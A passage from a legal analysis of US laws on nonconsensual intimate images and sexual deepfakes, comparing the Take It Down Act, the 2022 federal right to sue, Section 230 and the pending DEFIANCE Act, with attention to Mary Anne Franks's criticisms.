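Franks's strongest objection to the criminal part of the Act is that it exempts anyone who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself". She fears that this would protect a man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner. She said CCRI repeatedly raised the problem with the sponsors, who did not fix it. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) also calls the exception a loophole.

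A court could read the exception as covering only pictures in which the publisher appears alone, but it would probably resolve any real doubt in the defendant's favor. The sponsors could have used the safer wording in S. 412, which limited the same exception to sharing done "reasonably and in good faith". The forgery offense has the same defect. Read literally, its exception might even protect someone who adds his own likeness to a fake sex scene with his victim.

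### The three test images under both texts

Both S. 412 and the Take It Down Act cover the authentic image, provided that the other conditions apply.

The face swap is harder to fit into S. 412. The 2019 version of SHIELD had excluded "simulated" content. S. 412 dropped that exclusion, and its definition included a person "who is depicted engaging in sexually explicit conduct". A prosecutor could argue that a fake sex video depicts the victim that way, even though the body belongs to someone else. But the bill also required an expectation of privacy, and it is hard to say that a man who takes a woman's face from a public profile and adds it to commercial pornography obtained or created the image in circumstances where she expected privacy. The generated nude runs into the same problem, so S. 412 probably covered neither.

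The forgery offense in the Take It Down Act requires a lack of consent instead of an expectation of privacy. It covers an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone created or altered with software, if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic one. This excludes an obvious cartoon and may exclude a crude face swap. The offense punishes publishing the image or threatening to publish it, not making it, although *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes it as criminalizing creation as well.

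Franks said that CCRI had worked with several members of Congress on a provision for deepfakes, because they are "a slightly different matter", and that the Act adopted the term "digital forgery" at CCRI's suggestion. The Act's separate offense for deepfakes fits that view. Franks had changed her position since 2017, when she preferred to leave manipulated images to defamation law.

The Take It Down Act takes its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from the 2022 right to sue, 15 U.S.C. 6851, not from SHIELD. It then defines a digital forgery as "any intimate visual depiction" that someone made or altered with technology. If the borrowed term covered only authentic images, the forgery offense would cover almost nothing, and a court would try hard to avoid that result. Whether the term is limited to authentic images is less settled for the part of the Act that Franks opposed.

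### The 48-hour removal duty

The Take It Down Act includes a removal system that SHIELD lacked. It requires websites and apps that mainly host users' content, or that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images, to let people request the removal of such images. A platform has 48 hours after receiving a valid request to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, including against nonprofits, which are normally outside its authority.

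Franks called the criminal provisions "the win that we want to celebrate" but hoped a court would block the removal system. She argued that the system is too broad because it leaves out the crime's exceptions, such as the one for matters of public concern. CCRI gave the example of a journalist's photographs of a topless protest, the Associated Press reported. Copyright takedown rules require some statements under penalty of perjury and make people liable for knowingly false claims, but the Act requires only a signed request and a brief statement of good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual. Franks expected a flood of false complaints that would delay the real ones, and CCRI warned in a statement published in Gizmodo that the system would "likely be counter-productive for victims".

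The prediction about delay is plausible but speculative. Her point about the text is stronger, because a platform can receive a removal request for an image that is legal to publish, and the Act gives the person who posted it no way to appeal.

She also thought the removal duty accidentally leaves out deepfakes. It refers only to an "intimate visual depiction", and in her view the 2022 statute that defines this term covers only authentic images. The Congressional Research Service found arguments on both sides. Congress mentioned digital forgeries separately in the criminal part but not in the removal part, which supports Franks's reading. But it also defined a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the term includes forgeries as well as authentic images.

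The Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, sponsored the bill, argued for it in *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. It said that victims struggle to get images removed, and that suing is slow, expensive and often impossible when nobody knows who posted the picture. Franks had made nearly the same case against relying on lawsuits in 2013. This is a good argument for a duty to remove images, but it doesn't explain why that duty should lack penalties for false requests.

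Franks found it suspicious that critics who had called SHIELD too broad would accept the much broader Take It Down Act, which passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 to 2. Melania Trump had championed the bill, and Franks worried that the administration might use its removal system for political ends. Two other guests on the Lawfare podcast gave more ordinary explanations for its support. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress noted that it had already gained backing from both parties in a divided Congress. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested that platforms found it cheaper to implement than other proposals, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. These explanations and Franks's suspicion can both be partly right.

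Platforms' duties took effect on May 19, 2026. The next day, Newsroom America (2026) reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which asks people to report platforms that miss the deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet. Its notice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) tells victims that the removal duty includes deepfakes, contrary to Franks's reading. A platform that disagreed with the FTC could still ask a court to decide, and the answer would depend largely on the definition Congress wrote in 2022.

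## What does the 2022 right to sue cover, and how would the DEFIANCE Act extend it to deepfakes?

The House voted in March 2021 to make sharing nonconsensual intimate images a federal crime. The bill then went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Hanson (2023), in *The 2022 Violence Against Women Act (VAWA) Reauthorization*. The version that became law instead gave victims a right to sue. It was part of a large spending act that President Biden signed on March 15, 2022, and the right took effect that October.

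*VAWA 2022 Reauthorization* summarizes the law section by section on behalf of two Democratic and two Republican senators, including Feinstein and Durbin. It describes the right to sue, in section 1309, but does not mention the House's criminal provision or explain its absence. A civil claim avoids the ACLU's objection that the SHIELD Act gave police too much discretion. That may have influenced the Senate, but this is a guess. The 2022 law also created grants to help state and local authorities investigate and prosecute cybercrimes, including the distribution of intimate images without consent, so Congress was willing to pay for criminal enforcement under other laws.

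Neither the summary nor the statute names section 1309's drafter or mentions Franks or CCRI. Franks's 2014 federal model also included a right to sue, but that doesn't show that she drafted the section.

### Who can sue, and what they must prove

The 2022 right to sue is in 15 U.S.C. 6851, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. A person can sue someone who used the internet or another interstate channel to disclose an intimate image of her without her consent. She must prove that the defendant knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had, but she doesn't have to prove that he meant to hurt her.

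"Disclose" includes transferring an image or making it accessible, so sending it to one friend counts as disclosure. Consent must be "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary", and free from force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not establish consent to its distribution, and giving it to one person does not establish consent for that person or anyone else to pass it on. If the victim is a child, incapacitated or dead, a guardian, a relative or someone the court appoints can sue on the victim's behalf, but the defendant can never take that role.

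The statute does not require a reasonable expectation of privacy. Vermont's case against Rebekah VanBuren failed on that element, so the woman whose pictures VanBuren posted could probably have won a suit under a law like this one. Omitting the element makes the law more useful to victims but somewhat harder to defend under the First Amendment, although the Congressional Research Service noted that the law's mental-state requirement and public-interest exception resemble those in state laws that courts had upheld.

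The law has broad exceptions. Nobody can sue over commercial pornography unless someone used force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion to produce it. The law also exempts good-faith disclosures to police, in legal proceedings, for medical purposes, or to report or investigate unlawful content or unwelcome conduct. It exempts matters of public concern or interest, and disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown. An image taken in a public place is covered only if the person shown did not voluntarily display what it shows, or did not consent to the sexual conduct.

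The definition of an intimate image mistakenly lists "an identifiable individual engaging in sexually explicit conduct" among the ways an image can show bodily fluids. Read literally, the definition might not cover a sex video in which neither nudity nor fluids are visible. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, and both later bills discussed below would move the phrase to its proper place.

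### What a victim can win, and Franks's objections to lawsuits

A successful plaintiff can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus attorneys' fees and other costs. She can recover the fixed sum without proving any loss, and actual damages can be higher, so Feinstein and colleagues are wrong to describe the damages as "up to $150,000". The statute does not specify whether someone who shares ten pictures owes the fixed sum once or ten times.

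The court can also order the defendant to stop displaying or disclosing the image. When it does, it can protect the confidentiality of a plaintiff who uses a pseudonym. The statute doesn't give plaintiffs an automatic right to use a pseudonym, and *Sharing of Intimate Images Without Consent*, a Department of Justice guide for victims, suggests asking the court for permission.

These terms answer some of Franks's 2013 objections to relying on civil suits. The fixed sum helps a victim who cannot put a dollar amount on her humiliation, and the prospect of recovering fees may persuade a lawyer to take her case. Confidentiality orders reduce the risk that a lawsuit will draw more attention to her name. But she still has to find out who posted the image, and the government will not represent her. She recovers legal fees only at the end, if she wins and the defendant can pay.

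*The Price of Inaction* (Eghbal, 2025) describes two state-law cases that illustrate the remaining problems. In Texas, D.L. sued her former partner, Marques Jamal Jackson, who had posted intimate images of her on several websites and in a public folder that he shared with her family, friends and colleagues. In 2023 a jury awarded her $1.2 billion, including $1 billion in punitive damages. Almost no individual could pay that much, so the verdict reflects the jury's anger more than the amount victims can collect.

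Katie Hill, a former member of Congress, sued her former husband and two publications in California over intimate pictures of her. A judge dismissed her claims on free-speech grounds and ordered her to pay about $220,000 in legal fees, and she later filed for bankruptcy. The 2022 federal law provides legal fees only for plaintiffs, which would have reduced her risk of having to pay the other side's. It might not have saved her claims against the publications, because it too has an exception for matters of public concern.

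The federal right was still a substantial change for many victims. Eghbal counts forty-eight states that had criminal laws against this conduct in April 2023, but only twelve that had a specific civil law letting victims sue. The right to sue does not resolve Franks's strongest objection, which is that most victims want the image removed first. A court order can stop the person who posted the image, but it does not automatically bind the websites that have copied it.

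### Why Section 230 still protects platforms

The 2022 law does not mention Section 230, whose exception for federal crimes does not extend to civil claims. A court could decide that the newer, more specific statute overrides Section 230 for these images. The Congressional Research Service thought this unlikely, because the Supreme Court discourages judges from finding that Congress has repealed a law without saying so. A federal appeals court had already rejected a similar argument about another right to sue that Congress created after Section 230. More likely, both laws apply, so victims can sue the people who create or develop the unlawful content, but not platforms that only host it.

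Some websites can still be sued. In certain courts, a site loses protection if it directly and materially contributed to what made the content illegal. Actively encouraging people to post nonconsensual images might be enough. In 2021 and 2022, some federal trial courts let certain claims proceed against pornographic sites that allegedly curated playlists of illegal videos or otherwise promoted them. A plaintiff using the 2022 law would also have to prove that the site knew she had not consented, or was reckless about whether she had.

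Section 230 creates a less obvious problem because it protects users as well as companies. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that many intimate images are selfies, which the person who posts them did not create. Under a very broad reading of Section 230, a man could claim immunity after uploading a picture that his former girlfriend had sent him privately. That reading would leave the 2022 law with very little effect, which is a good reason for courts to reject it.

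Eghbal wants Congress to override Section 230 for these claims. A company that knew about an image and failed to remove it would then count as distributing it further, and the victim could sue. The Take It Down Act does not give victims that right and leaves enforcement of its removal duty to the Federal Trade Commission. But Eghbal's proposal would also give companies a strong reason to delete every image that anyone complained about, including legal ones. Franks sees the same danger in the Take It Down Act's removal duty.

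### Does the 2022 law cover deepfakes?

The statute defines a "depicted individual" as someone "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the image and who is identifiable. That wording suggests Congress had authentic images in mind, and Franks reads the law the same way. But the definition has less effect than it seems to, because the statute uses the term only once elsewhere, in the exception for commercial pornography. The right to sue belongs to "an individual whose intimate visual depiction is disclosed", and the definition of an intimate image refers to an "identifiable individual", a phrase the statute never defines.

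A deepfake victim could therefore argue that she doesn't need to show that her body appears. A defendant would reply that Congress must have meant its definition to matter, and that the drafter used the wrong term elsewhere. The defendant probably has the better argument, though the three test images raise different problems.

The 2022 right to sue clearly covers the authentic image. A face swap also shows part of the victim's body, since it shows the face. But the exposed parts must be those "of an identifiable individual", which raises the same difficulty as in Franks's 2014 texts and Speier's 2016 bill. The victim could make the same replies, but they are far from certain to succeed.

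A generated nude is the weakest case because it shows none of the woman's real body. A real photograph that software has "undressed" is closer to the face swap, since her face and perhaps her arms are real but the nudity is invented.

### Two attempts to rewrite the section

The U.S. Senate's *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act*, a 2024 draft, would have dealt with the gap directly by adding a second kind of depicted individual, someone who appears in an image "as a result of digitization or by means of digital manipulation". All three test images would clearly have qualified if the fakes were realistic.

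Under a strange rule in the draft, consent would have been valid only in a signed, plain-language agreement that described the image, for authentic images as well as deepfakes. A woman who posted a nude picture of her husband with his spoken permission could have faced a lawsuit if they later divorced. She could have argued that she was not reckless about his consent, but the rule would have undermined that defense.

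The draft would also have made it a crime to disclose or threaten to disclose a sexual deepfake. The maximum sentence was two years, or ten if the deepfake could reasonably be expected to facilitate violence or affect government proceedings, including elections. Congress did not pass the draft, and the Take It Down Act later created a different crime.

The Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits (DEFIANCE) Act would not change criminal law. The table compares the 2022 law with the 2024 draft and the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the U.S. Senate passed in January 2026.

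| | 2022 law | Preventing Deepfakes draft | DEFIANCE Act, 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital forgeries | probably not covered | covered | covered |
| Conduct | disclosing | disclosing | disclosing; for forgeries, also making, possessing to share, or soliciting and receiving |
| Valid consent | affirmative and voluntary | signed written agreement | affirmative, competent and voluntary |
| Fixed damages | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 or $250,000 |
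| Punitive damages | not mentioned | yes | yes |
| Orders to delete images | not mentioned | not mentioned | yes |
| Deadline for suing | none stated | none stated | 10 years |

The DEFIANCE Act defines an "intimate digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software. The image must falsely represent the person or the content that makes it intimate, and a reasonable person must be unable to distinguish it from an authentic image. An image that meets these conditions is covered even if it is labeled as fake.

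The requirement that the image be false is new. The U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024) counted any realistic intimate image created by "modifying" an authentic one as a "digital forgery", so a real nude photograph with a brightness filter might have qualified. Under the later text, the filtered photograph would remain an ordinary intimate image.

Oddly, the DEFIANCE Act keeps the phrase that caused the trouble in 2022. It still defines an "identifiable individual" as someone "whose body appears in whole or in part", though now in either an intimate image or a forgery. A defendant could argue that a generated nude contains nobody's body, but he would probably lose, because the definition of a forgery includes images that software "created" and the bill's findings mention forgeries that are "wholly fictitious". The findings also describe face swaps and "undressed" photographs, so those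 are more clearly covered. The wording in the Preventing Deepfakes draft would have avoided the argument.

The bill also extends the 2022 law's exception for commercial pornography to forgeries, which could cause more trouble. The exception covers material subject to federal record-keeping rules for pornography. A man who had put a woman's face into a commercial film might claim that the result was still such material. Courts would have good reason to resist a reading that excluded such a common kind of deepfake, but the sponsors could easily have ruled it out.

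### What the DEFIANCE Act adds to the right to sue

The 2022 law lets a victim sue only over disclosure. The DEFIANCE Act would also let a victim sue someone who knowingly made or possessed a forgery intending to disclose it, or who solicited and received one. In each case, the defendant must have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the victim did not consent. Under the 2024 version of the bill, a person who solicited a forgery could have been liable even without receiving it.

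A separate claim covers someone who makes a forgery without intending to share it. The victim must also prove that he knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making it harmed her or was reasonably likely to. Suppose a student uses an app to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph and keeps it on his phone, where she finds it. The Take It Down Act would not apply unless he published the image or threatened to, but she might be able to sue him under the DEFIANCE Act.

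Some of the changes would also help victims whose images are authentic. Fixed damages would rise to $250,000 if the conduct was connected to an actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment by the defendant, or directly caused someone else to commit one. If a man posted a picture with the victim's address and a stranger then stalked her, she could seek the higher sum from the man who posted it if she could prove that the post caused the stalking.

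A plaintiff could instead claim actual damages, including the defendant's profits. To establish those profits, she would have to prove only his gross revenue, and he would have to show which expenses to deduct. This option would be most useful against someone who sells deepfakes. Courts could also award punitive damages and order defendants to delete images. They could seal documents and keep the images in the court's custody during the case.

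The DEFIANCE Act would give victims ten years to sue, starting when they reasonably discovered the violation or turned eighteen, whichever came later. The 2022 law sets no deadline, so the general federal limit of four years probably applies. More time should help victims who need years to identify the person responsible. The bill's findings state that victims may be unable to tell who made a forgery, but the bill gives them no new way to find out.

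### Free speech and platforms

Supporters argue that the bill threatens little legitimate speech. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of politicians' positions, reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology endorsed the 2024 version because it would have minimal effect on valuable speech. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation supports the current version because it targets people who make and spread the images rather than platforms. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, also says in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the bill's specific wording protects online speech.

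Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected in June 2024 that the bill was too broad and could bring a flood of lawsuits against platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes. There is little support for her objection in the text, which requires that a defendant acted knowingly. The bill also, by its terms, does not "impair, supersede, or limit" other federal law, which should preserve Section 230 for platforms that host other people's forgeries. A company that makes a forgery with its own software would have a weaker claim to that protection, though the victim would still have to prove that the company made the forgery knowingly.

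The constitutional case for covering deepfakes is less clear than the case for covering authentic images. State courts upheld laws on authentic images partly to protect privacy, but a forgery does not reveal anything true about the victim's body. A clearly labeled fake also may not damage her reputation by deceiving anyone. According to the bill's findings, however, labels do not reduce the harm, and victims lose control of their likeness and identity. The state courts also relied on psychological harm, which a labeled forgery can cause.

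The claim over making a forgery in private seems the most vulnerable part, because the defendant may not have communicated anything to anyone. The existing exception for matters of public concern would still apply to shared images, and an artist who made a realistic sexual satire of a politician could rely on it. It is hard to predict whether a court would accept that defense.

Franks does not appear to have taken a public position on the DEFIANCE Act. In Action Network's *Tell Congress to Pass The DEFIANCE Act*, the Sexual Violence Prevention Association says it worked with victims and Congress to draft the bill. The bill and the Take It Down Act both use the term "digital forgery." Franks says the Take It Down Act adopted the term at CCRI's suggestion, but the shared term does not establish who wrote the DEFIANCE Act.

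### Why the House has not voted

The Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act on July 23, 2024, and again on January 13, 2026. In the House, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, leads the bill with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, and it has nearly sixty cosponsors.

Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a Politico report in which four anonymous people working on the bill said Republican leaders were blocking it to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential campaign. People working on a stalled bill have reason to blame its opponents. But Lee, the lead Republican on the bill, expressed "growing concern" and said such considerations should not prevent a vote. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important but offered no timetable.

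On November 17, 2026, Ocasio-Cortez and Paris Hilton held a news conference outside the Capitol to demand a vote, as Williams (2026) reported in *Capitol Lens*. Hilton, whose former boyfriend leaked an explicit video of her when she was nineteen, told reporters that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol* (2026). On December 2, Semblen still listed the bill as awaiting a House vote. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again in both chambers.
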